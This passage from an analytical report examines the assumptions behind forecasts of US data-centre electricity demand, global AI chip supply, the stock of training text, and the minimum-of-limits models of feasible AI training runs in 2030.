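4. It projected that world output would rise from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030, an average of 10.7% a year. Six years of output, about 39 million chips, could serve 63 GW of new data centres.

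Meeting the US forecasts would therefore require 90% of the world's new chips. London Economics International considered this unrealistic because the US accounted for slightly less than half of global chip demand and other regions were expanding too.

The figures in the second step are consistent with Nvidia's H100, which draws up to 700 watts. The firm assumed that computing takes 59% of the equipment's power and that cooling and other building loads add 20%. This gives 700 ÷ 0.59 × 1.2, or about 1,420 watts per chip, for 2023. The firm then raised this figure by 3% a year, the rate at which power per square millimetre of silicon had grown since 2016.

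Most of the firm's choices made the forecasts easier to meet. It used the low case where a forecaster gave a range, and it counted no growth in the missing 23% of the market. The 59% share for computing is the bottom of a published range of 59–76%. A lower share means more electricity per chip, so the same 57 GW requires fewer chips.

Still, it is unlikely but not impossible that the US would need 90% of the supply. The firm's verdict also depends on the premise that US buyers could not get much more than half of the world's chips, and its own evidence makes that limit look flexible. The US share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 31% in fiscal 2023 to 47% in fiscal 2025, though that is still far below 90%. But under the firm's supply estimate, the total is already close to impossible. If data centres in the missing areas, which include New York, Florida and Tennessee, grew by just 6 GW between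 them, the US alone would need every new chip in the world.

### How fast can chip output grow?

Both verdicts depend on the estimate of 10.7% annual growth. The firm assumed that output grew 19% in 2024 and would grow 11% in 2025, 10% a year until 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. It took these rates from the high end of forecasts for the sales or manufacturing capacity of the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are only part of that industry's output, and their production can grow much faster than the total if manufacturers move capacity to them from other products.

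The next table keeps the firm's other assumptions, including output of about 4.6 million chips in 2024, and changes only the growth rate after that.

| Annual growth after 2024 | World output in 2030 | World output, 2025–2030 | Share the US would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, slowing to 7.6% | 7.9 million | 39 million | 90% |
| 30% | 22 million | 76 million | 46% |
| 50% | 52 million | 143 million | 24% |

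If the world's chip output grew about 27% a year, the US could meet all the forecasts with half of it, close to its current share. Changing the annual growth rate by less than twenty percentage points is therefore enough to make an unrealistic total realistic.

Manufacturing capacity for the processors themselves may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The supply of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, was not the limit. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) extends the back-calculation by converting chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they use and comparing each with global supply.

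### Chips, watts and computing power

Sales data show that the supply estimate was already too low when the firm published it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales by five large designers from company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports. Its quarterly figures add up to about 8.5 million AI chips in 2024, nearly twice the 4.6 million in the firm's model, and 7.7 million in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with the model's 5.1 million for the whole year. London Economics International had noted that the forecasts implied over 6 million new US chips in 2025, far more than world output in 2023, and took this as a sign that even near-term forecasts were too high.

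One reason for the gap is that the firm counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Google and Amazon design their own, and Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about 3.7 million of the chips in 2024. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and its estimates for Amazon are the weakest.

The two counts are also based on different definitions of an AI chip. The firm started from a report that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, whereas Epoch AI counts about 1.3 million Nvidia chips for that year. The larger figure probably includes many smaller processors. The number of chips is therefore a poor measure for comparing supply with demand, because one chip may draw several times as much power as another.

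The difference between units matters even more for growth rates. These totals come from adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the same quarter in two consecutive years:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.3 million | 2.7 million | 1.2x |
| Rated power of those chips | 1.1 GW | 2.1 GW | 2.0x |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 1.4 million | 3.9 million | 2.9x |

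The power figure for 2024 leaves out an older Amazon chip with no listed rating, so the true increase is probably slightly less than twofold. The number of chips grew by about 20%, not far from the firm's assumption. The larger error was in the average power per chip, which rose by roughly half in a year, while the firm assumed 3%. Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100.

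The firm arrived at its low figure by holding the area of silicon in each chip constant, because a factory that makes larger chips from the same wafers makes fewer of them. That would be sound if the firm had started from an area of silicon, but it started from a number of chips, so the calculation left out the change to larger ones.

Comparing both quantities in watts avoids the problem. The chips sold in the first three quarters of 2025 have a combined rating of about 5.5 GW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and other overheads, which gives about 14 GW of data-centre capacity. The firm's model allows for only 7.7 GW worldwide in the full year. *AI Chip Sales* mentions two as a typical multiplier, which is close to the firm's own, and this still gives 11 GW.

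If sales had stopped growing after the third quarter of 2025, output from 2025 to 2030 would support about 125 GW of data centres with the higher multiplier, and the US forecasts would need 46% of it. With a multiplier of two, they would need 57%. Some new chips replace old ones and so add nothing to demand. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assume that AI chips last five years on average. Subtracting replacements on that basis raises the share to 77%, which would again look doubtful. But if the power of the chips sold each year grew by 30% annually after 2025, even this stricter calculation would give only about a third.

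Recent growth has been faster than that, at the 2.5x a year mentioned earlier. Epoch AI, which published that figure in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), saw some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

That figure measures computing power, so it can't be used directly in the fourth step of the back-calculation. An analyst who assumed 2.5x annual growth in the number of chips, starting from 4.6 million, would get more than a billion chips in 2030, and the US share would drop to 2%. Computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost the same number as in Epoch AI's table for the third quarter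 of 2025, but the newer chips have about 2.5 times as much computing power.

If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, as it has among leading AI chips, 2.5x annual growth in computing power means the rated power of new chips grows about 1.8x a year. That rate shouldn't be extended to 2030 either, because power or money would probably run short first. The chips sold in that year alone would need roughly 300 GW, nearly a tenth of the world's current average electricity generation.

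The forecasts also look less extreme beside an estimate based on expected equipment purchases. Smith and colleagues project that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Averaged over the year, that is an increase of 52 GW, compared with the 57 GW that London Economics International judged not credible. The two figures are close partly by chance, because their estimate covers the whole country and describes average use, while a utility may forecast peak demand or connection capacity. Data centres use only about half of their connection capacity, so the same growth equals 104 GW of connection capacity.

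The Berkeley projection also depends on market forecasts of chip sales. It counts all of Google's, Amazon's and Meta's custom chips as being in the US, and it assumes no supply chain or grid constraints. The projection therefore does not confirm the utilities' forecasts, but it does mean that chip supply, as analysts understood it by late 2025, is no reason to reject them.

### One data centre, five requests

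The firm's other argument is that developers often ask several utilities to supply the same data centre, and each utility may include the project in its forecast.

Developers apply in several places because arranging power takes longer than building the data centre. A data centre takes two to three years to design, permit and build, and some customers hope for six to nine months. For clean-energy projects that began operating in 2023, the median time from requesting a grid connection to producing power was five years. With several applications, a developer can choose the utility that offers the earliest date or the best price. Applying costs little, since the developer normally signs a binding contract only after the utility has worked out the cost and timing of the connection.

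Suppose a developer plans one data centre of 500 megawatts (MW) and applies to five utilities. If all five include it in full, it adds 2,500 MW to their combined forecasts. More careful utilities might multiply the request by the chance that the project comes to their area. If each puts that chance at 60%, the project still adds 1,500 MW, three times the true figure. None of these estimates is unreasonable on its own, because any of the five could win the project. The total is right only if the five probabilities add up to 100%, and a utility that sees only its own request can't check that.

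In the earlier example of five companies competing for four transformers, a shortage delayed one of five real projects. Here there was only one project, so more chips, power plants or money would not make the total correct.

London Economics International collected statements from several parts of the industry. A manager at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern states, said that companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". Public interest groups told the federal energy regulator that PJM could not cross-check requests made to different utilities. An executive at the pipeline company Williams said that projects are also counted two or three times when several companies, each developing part of the same project, approach suppliers separately.

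Estimates of the scale are rough. According to CIO Dive, Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs a grid-software company, said that utilities receive five to ten times as many requests as there will be data centres. The president of a shale gas producer expected only 10% of announced projects to go ahead. Both figures are informed opinions rather than counts, and they mix duplicates with projects that fail for other reasons. Microsoft, for instance, paused $1 billion of construction in Ohio, but that isn't evidence that the plans were counted twice.

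The chip figures limit how much duplication the forecasts can contain. If the 57 GW were inflated five- to tenfold, true growth over six years would be only 6 to 11 GW. But the chips sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2025 were enough for 11 to 14 GW, and a US share of about 45% would be 5 to 6 GW. Some of those chips were not yet running, and some replaced older ones. Even so, US growth would have to nearly stop for the six-year total to be that low. The forecasts therefore can't exceed actual demand by as much as requests exceed real projects. Utilities already give less weight to early requests, which would explain much of the difference, although they have little experience on which to base the weights.

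Duplication is still a serious problem for the individual utility. Even if the national forecast were exactly right, a utility in Georgia could build a power plant for data centres that end up in Texas, and its other customers would pay for most of the plant. Even when a data centre does get built in Georgia, those customers can be left paying for the plant after it closes, because a gas plant has an economic life of 30 to 40 years and a data centre about 15.

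Contracts can reduce the number of speculative requests. Several utilities charge large customers for at least 50–85% of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, but some require this commitment for only a year. Microsoft advised Georgia's regulator to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments. That would remove most duplicate requests, since a developer is unlikely to sign five such contracts for one building. But it would also miss genuine projects at an earlier stage, which matters when a power plant takes longer to build than the data centre it serves.

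### Interests and replies

The Southern Environmental Law Center had an interest in the result. The American Public Power Association pointed out that the group has voiced concerns about the environmental effects of data centres, and lower forecasts weaken the case for new gas plants and pipelines. Utilities have the opposite interest, because a regulated utility that owns its power plants earns a return on what it builds and so has little reason to doubt new demand.

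The client's interest is easier to see in how firmly the firm presented the result than in the first two steps of the calculation, where it repeatedly chose values that favoured the forecasts. London Economics International wrote in its press release, *LEI finds headline US data center energy demand could not be supported* (2025), that the conclusion holds "even under optimistic scenarios for global chip manufacturing growth". But the study contains only one supply scenario. A second one with 30% growth would have shown how much the conclusion depended on the assumed growth rate.

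Neither CIO Dive nor the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, included a reply from a utility or a chip analyst in its coverage. CIO Dive mentioned two other estimates. The US Department of Energy had just estimated that the country would need 100 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, half of it for data centres. Scenarios from Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, put AI power demand in 2030 at about 16 to 65 GW. The regional forecasts are towards the high end of these estimates but not outside them.

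### An earlier forecast with too many chips

In December 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028, an overestimate it has since had to correct. It produced the two ends of this range by setting every uncertain parameter to its highest or lowest value at once, and it gave no central estimate.

Eighteen months later, Smith and colleagues found that use in 2024 had been at the low end of that range. The earlier report had relied on shipment figures for 2023 and 2024 that analysts later reduced. It had also assumed that servers answering users' requests run at 40% of their capacity on average. Industry experts now think the figure is much lower, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. The new report assumes the average will reach only 20% by 2030.

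Analysts have also cut their forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030, by as much as half. But the same analysts raised their forecasts of revenue from AI chips, because they now expect customers to buy fewer but larger and more expensive ones. The new central electricity estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is still in the middle of the old range. As in the London Economics study, a change in the number of chips was a poor guide to electricity use without the power per chip.

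The new report still includes a range that combines all the extremes, from 521 to 843 TWh in 2030, and describes it as a "stress test". It also includes scenarios that each change one assumption or two closely related ones. The highest of these, in which servers answering requests are busier and use more power when idle, reaches 782 TWh. Readers can therefore see that these two assumptions account for most of the gap between the central estimate of 649 TWh and the top of the range.

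Newer forecasts have not always been lower. In early 2025, the IEA used a broadly similar method to project about 430 TWh for US data centres in 2030, a third less than the Berkeley estimate of 2026. Smith and colleagues cite this difference as an example of how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip shipments.

Past overestimates are also a weak guide to current forecasts because the main source of electricity savings has changed. During the 2010s, companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres, which let digital services expand without a similar rise in electricity use. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies can't repeat this gain because they have used efficient data centres from the start.

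## Data growth and the supply of training text

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so an analyst who projects compute and chooses a number of tokens per parameter has also fixed the amount of training text. Analysts often don't state this amount, and it can exceed everything people have written.

### From compute to tokens

The usual ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after a language model from 2022. It comes from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

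loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the next word is rarely fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If the two exponents are about equal, the best use of extra compute is to increase parameters and tokens in proportion. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × (*D* / 20) × *D*, or 0.3*D*², which gives:

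tokens = √(compute / 0.3)

Data therefore grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows 4x a year, data has to grow 2x a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 in a 2024 analysis, needs about 800 trillion tokens. Sharma's Optimistic run of 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP needs 10¹⁸ tokens, which is 125 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books, for every person alive.

The square root is only an approximation. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted exponents of 0.283 for parameters and 0.435 for data, which make the best amount of data grow as compute to the power 0.39. A 10,000-fold increase in compute would then need 38 times as much data instead of 100 times. But their models had at most 600 million parameters, and developers have recently increased data faster than the square-root rule predicts. Epoch AI's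 *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets recently grew 2.7x a year, while the square-root rule gives about 2.1x for compute growing 4.5x. Companies often train smaller models on extra text because smaller models are cheaper to run, which could explain the difference.

### How much text there is

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of deduplicated text. (The summary gives the figure as 500 trillion words, which would be about a third more tokens.) The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for collections that already exist, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow about 7% a year, or 50% by 2030. If demand for data doubles every year, that growth delays the point when demand exceeds supply by only seven months.

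A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need slightly more than the 750 trillion tokens available in 2030. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) cites disclosed training sets of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Growing 2.7x a year, a dataset of 40 trillion tokens in 2025 would reach 750 trillion in about three years.

The estimate of 500 trillion tokens also includes two adjustments that cancel out. Epoch AI assumes that poor quality reduces the value of the text fivefold and that developers train on it five times. If repetition added no value, the usable stock in 2030 would be 150 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

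Images and video could add to the supply. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 900 trillion. That is less than twice the text alone, so by the square-root rule it allows only about three times the compute, although Epoch AI writes that it would allow training runs ten times as large.

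The number of tokens per image depends on the encoding. Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 plausible, and one existing model uses 1,024. At 1,024 tokens per image, the same images and video would come to 20 quadrillion tokens but contain no more information.

Epoch AI's range for all the data available by 2030 runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion. Epoch AI multiplies a set of favourable values to show how the total could reach the top of that range. The next table compares those values with its central guesses, multiplied in the same way.

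| Step | Central guesses | High-end illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.5 quadrillion tokens | 2 quadrillion |
| Images and seconds of video | 20 trillion × 22 tokens = 0.44 quadrillion | 40 trillion × 100 tokens = 4 quadrillion |
| Growth by 2030 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Left after quality filtering | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |
| Passes over the data | × 5 | × 10 |
| Total | 1.4 quadrillion | 24 quadrillion |

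Each value in the last column is at most five times its central guess, but the total is 17 times its central guess. Epoch AI offers this calculation only as an illustration and takes its range from a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation uses a correlation of 0.7 between the stocks of text, images and video, because an internet with more of one probably has more of the others.

Compute grows as the square of data, so the 50-fold range in tokens means a roughly 2,500-fold range in compute. Sharma's Optimistic run would still need 50 times the top of that range.

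### Training on the same text again

A developer can train a model on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Further passes brought useful gains until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at about the fortieth.

Newer experiments suggest that repetition is worth less for larger models. Qin and colleagues trained models on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and measured how much new text the repeated tokens could replace:

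effective tokens = *D* × (1 + *R* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*R*)))

Here *r* is the number of extra passes and *R* is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the fresh text. In their fit, *R* falls as the model grows and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, their central values give an *R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 2 for one with 3 billion. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters, for which the same formula gives 0.04, so repetition would add at most 4%. That extrapolates the model size almost 70,000-fold, too far to trust the number, but it still makes a constant fivefold gain from repetition look doubtful.

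This is also a problem for the high-end illustration, which combines ten passes over the data with a very large stock of text. If more data makes each pass less valuable, the large stock reduces the benefit of the ten passes. Epoch AI's list of correlations does not include one between stock size and the number of passes.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that repetition can even do harm. Each extra pass over the data caused more overfitting than the last, meaning that the models fitted their training text at the expense of new text. Overfitting was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes predicted new text better than a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. Strong weight decay, a technique that keeps the parameters small, reduced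 the overfitting penalty by about 70%, so better training methods could recover some of the value of repetition.

A developer who runs out of text can also spend more compute on a larger model. Using the Chinchilla formula, Epoch AI calculates that a developer might undertrain a model by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell to a tenth. Results were less encouraging in the small experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which used 200 million tokens and standard methods. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduced the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A shortage of text is therefore a soft constraint on compute, because developers can still add more, but with less benefit.

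### Sparse models need more text

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, need more training data than dense models, even though only some of their parameters are active for each token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that, at a fixed compute budget, the best number of active parameters falls as a model becomes sparser. With fewer active parameters, the model has to train on more tokens to use the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirmed the fall in active parameters at five compute budgets.

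*Slowdown After 2028* takes the size of the effect from a graph in the 2025 paper. A model that uses one in eight of its parameters needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about 6 times as many. Meta measured an optimum of 40 tokens per parameter for its dense Llama 3 model, so the post suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser design. With *t* tokens per active parameter, the number of training tokens needed becomes √(compute × *t* / 6).

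| Training run | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

According to the post's forecast, companies could afford the middle run by about 2028. At the higher ratio, the run would need almost twice the text on the web in 2030. Repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times would supply enough, but according to the post, this probably would not work well.

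The ratio of 240 is uncertain, because the experiments behind it used at most 10²¹ FLOP. Some developers already exceed it. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 480 tokens per active parameter, though a developer may choose a high ratio to make the model cheaper to run. A company short of text could use a less sparse model, which would save text but give up some compute efficiency. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that denser models keep their reasoning ability better when data is limited.

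### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

AI models can also write training text, which reduces the need for human-written text but uses more compute. In Epoch AI's estimate, a model with *N* parameters writes the text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. By the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10 × *N* parameters, so training it takes 6 × √10 × *N*, or about 19*N*, FLOP per token. Writing a token normally takes 2*N* FLOP, but the older model has to reason step by step to write well enough, which multiplies the compute by ten, to 20*N*. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it.

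On that estimate, a total budget of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would leave only 10²⁹ for training. If the developer also had to discard nine out of every ten generated texts, generation and training together would take more than eleven times as much compute as training alone. Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative and notes that quality usually stops improving once the compute used for each answer has increased 10- to 100-fold.

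Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of material such as worked solutions, rewritten text and synthesised tasks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes text written by stronger open models. Whoever has the strongest model has no stronger one to take text from, so this example is weak evidence that the largest training runs can use synthetic data in the same way.

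Evidence on rewriting existing text is mixed. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a mix with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times as fast. In their own experiments, rephrasing worked better than repetition for small models, but their formula implies that rephrasing becomes ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. They used a small model to do the rephrasing, and a better one might help more.

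Reinforcement learning looks more promising because it can use problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. It needs very little new text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens during this training from only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. If half of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, pretraining with the other half would need about 580 trillion tokens, which is less than the expected stock.

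*Slowdown After 2028* questions whether such training creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. It cites tests in which the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400. But most users care about performance on a single attempt, where the gains have been large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

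Pretraining has not visibly stalled for lack of text. Cotra and Denain analysed a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that began in February 2026, when the largest datasets should already have been using up a good part of the web. Better selection of text may also reduce the amount needed, since Patel and Han found a 12-fold efficiency gain from better datasets. A scenario that needs more human text than exists may therefore still be possible, but it has to include the compute for a substitute for the missing text and some reason to think the substitute works at that scale.

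### Storage and silicon

Storing 10¹⁸ tokens would be easy. At about four bytes each, they would take up 4 exabytes (4 × 10¹⁸ bytes), a tiny fraction of the world's storage. Forecasts of the world's total data are far larger. In its *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a US industry research consortium, warned that demand for silicon-based memory and storage was growing exponentially while silicon production grew only linearly. It warned that such memory would become too expensive for the largest uses within two decades.

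The size of any such shortage depends on which data the analyst counts. The market-research firm IDC estimated in 2021 that the world had created or copied 64 zettabytes (64 × 10²¹ bytes) of data in 2020, when its total storage capacity was 6.7 zettabytes. People and companies kept less than 2% of the new data into the following year. Most of the rest was temporary, such as streamed video. A model that assumed all the new data was stored would make 2020 itself look impossible. IDC expected data creation to grow 23% a year and storage capacity 19%. Over twenty years, those rates give 63x and 32x growth, so using the data-creation rate to project demand for storage would nearly double the result.

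Converting storage into silicon takes two more factors:

wafers needed = new storage (bits) × share stored on silicon chips ÷ bits per wafer

Hard disks and magnetic tape hold much of the world's data, so the share stored on silicon chips is well below 100%. Manufacturers also fit more bits on each wafer by stacking memory cells in layers. Exponential demand will always overtake linear supply eventually, but the timing depends heavily on how fast bits per wafer increase. If new storage and bits per wafer both grew 19% a year and the share stored on chips stayed the same, the number of wafers needed would not grow.

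## Models that take the smallest of several limits

A training run needs electricity, chips and data at the same time, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. An analyst can therefore calculate the largest run that each resource would allow on its own and take the smallest answer:

largest feasible run = min(power limit, chip limit, data limit, …)

If a company has enough power for 10²⁹ FLOP, enough chips for 10³⁰ and enough data for 10³¹, its largest run is 10²⁹ FLOP, and power is the limit. Doubling the number of chips would not change this, whereas it would double the result in a multiplicative model. Under this minimum rule, a very optimistic estimate for one resource does not inflate the result as long as another resource runs out first.

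The rule allows no substitution between resources. This is too pessimistic for data, which has the partial substitutes described in the previous section.

### Four limits on training runs in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI used the minimum rule in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* to test whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year. It estimated an 80% range for each of four limits, with a 10% chance that the true limit is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

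| Limit | Main cause | Largest run in 2030 (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Growth of US data-centre capacity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | Stock of text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | Steps that must happen one after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Together, the four limits gave a central estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and close to what the historical trend would reach by 2030. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

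The power estimate starts from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity, which grows to about 90 GW in 2030 at 15% a year. Data centres that do other work would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might get a third of that, or 10 GW, and use 80% of it, about 8 GW, for one training run. Because AI gets only what is left over, small changes in the growth rate have a large effect. AI would get about 12 GW with 10% growth and about 61 GW with 20%. This helps explain why the estimate for a single run spread over several sites ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

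A company can also train at one large campus, which Epoch AI expected to have 1 to 5 GW. Training across several sites needs fast connections between them as well as power. The power limit is therefore a small calculation of its own:

power limit = max(one campus, min(power at several sites, bandwidth between sites))

The minimum applies where a run needs both things, and the maximum where the company can choose between them.

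For chips, Epoch AI assumed that production would grow 30–100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. On the median path, one company could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By the power calculation described below, this run would need about 25 GW, so with only 8 GW, many of those chips would have no electricity.

Latency is the least familiar of the four. A model processes its training text in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. More chips can't shorten this sequence below a minimum time:

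shortest training time = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In one of Epoch AI's examples, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch and each batch holds 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 230 million batches. Training would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP and take roughly nine months even with unlimited chips. Slower communication between servers lowers this limit, and larger batches raise it.

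### How the model draws its inputs

The four ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation. For each input, Epoch AI guessed the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted a metalog distribution, a curve that can match all three percentiles without being symmetrical. It then kept percentages between 0% and 100% and annual growth factors above 1.

Some inputs also limit others. Data-centre capacity can't outgrow the projected expansion of the US power supply, non-AI data centres can't grow faster than data centres as a whole, and chip production can't exceed what the supply of silicon wafers allows. Most of these rules prevent contradictions. However, keeping growth factors above 1 excludes unlikely but possible futures in which chip production shrinks, for example after a war or a collapse in investment.

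Epoch AI linked the inputs with a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how the percentiles of several variables move together and leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged. Each draw takes three steps:

1. Draw one number for each input from a joint normal distribution with the chosen correlations.
2. Convert each number into its percentile. A draw one standard deviation above the mean, for example, is at the 84th percentile.
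3. Take the value at that percentile from the input's own distribution.

The correlations in this table are rank correlations (Spearman's rho), which compare the order of the values instead of their size. The model also links the stocks of text, images and video, as described in the previous section.

| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of data-centre power and of chip production | 0.5 | Large investments in chips bring investments in power |
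| Growth of data-centre power and size of the largest campus | 0.5 | Very large sites suggest that total demand is growing faster |
| Growth of data-centre power and bandwidth between sites | 0.3 | An effort to expand power probably extends to bandwidth |
| Run length and growth of data-centre power | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if power is scarce |
| Run length and growth of chip production | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if chips are scarce |
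| Run length and growth of chip efficiency | −0.7 | Developers train for longer if chips improve slowly |

The −0.7 reflects how developers choose the length of a run. If much better chips will arrive soon, a run that starts later can overtake one already under way, so very long runs make sense only when hardware improves slowly.

Two of the correlations seem to have the wrong sign. If developers train for longer when power is scarce, run length should be negatively correlated with growth in power. The model uses +0.5, which makes long runs more common when power is plentiful. The value for chip production has the same problem.

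The sign of the correlation between power and run length affects the width of the power limit's range because the limit multiplies the two. Suppose that available power has an 80% range of 2 to 45 GW, run length has an 80% range of two to nine months, and both are lognormal. The top of the 80% range for their product is then about 59 times the bottom if the correlation is +0.5, but only about 15 times if it is −0.5. The effect is probably smaller in Epoch AI's model because the correlation applies to the growth of power rather than the total. Still, the published range for the power limit spans a factor of 100, which is about the range produced by multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together. Uncertainty about chip efficiency may account for some of that width.

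A Gaussian copula also makes joint extremes fairly rare. At a rank correlation of 0.5, when one input is in its top 5%, the other is also in its top 5% about 25% of the time. For the top 1%, this falls to about 14%. If a surge of investment would push both power and chip production to record growth, the model understates how often they reach it together.

### Three favourable factors inside the power limit

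The minimum rule applies only between the limits. Each limit is still a product of several factors, so optimistic assumptions can compound inside it.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need is a good example. It starts with Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 MW. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large, but three changes would reduce the power it needs:

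- **Hardware:** chips become 1.28x as efficient each year, or about 4x by 2030.
- **Precision:** a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles efficiency.
- **Duration:** run length grows 20% a year, so a run of 72 days becomes one of about 216 days, or 3x as long.

Together, these give a combined factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW (5.6 GW before rounding).

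Epoch AI describes the result as 24x more "power-efficient", but only the first two factors save energy. A longer run uses the same energy over more time. Power therefore grows about 200-fold, while the energy for the run grows 625-fold, from 47 GWh to about 29 TWh. A scenario that used the 24x figure to estimate annual electricity consumption would underestimate it by a factor of three.

None of the three factors looks extreme, but the estimate depends on all of them. Without the switch to 8-bit numbers, the run would need 11 GW. If runs also stayed at 72 days, it would need 34 GW, more than the 30 GW Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres in the US.

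The −0.7 correlation between chip efficiency and run length also links the factors. To see its effect, suppose the hardware gain and the run length each have an 80% range from half to twice their central value, and the precision gain stays at 2x.

| Relation between hardware gain and run length | 80% range for the power needed |
|---|---|
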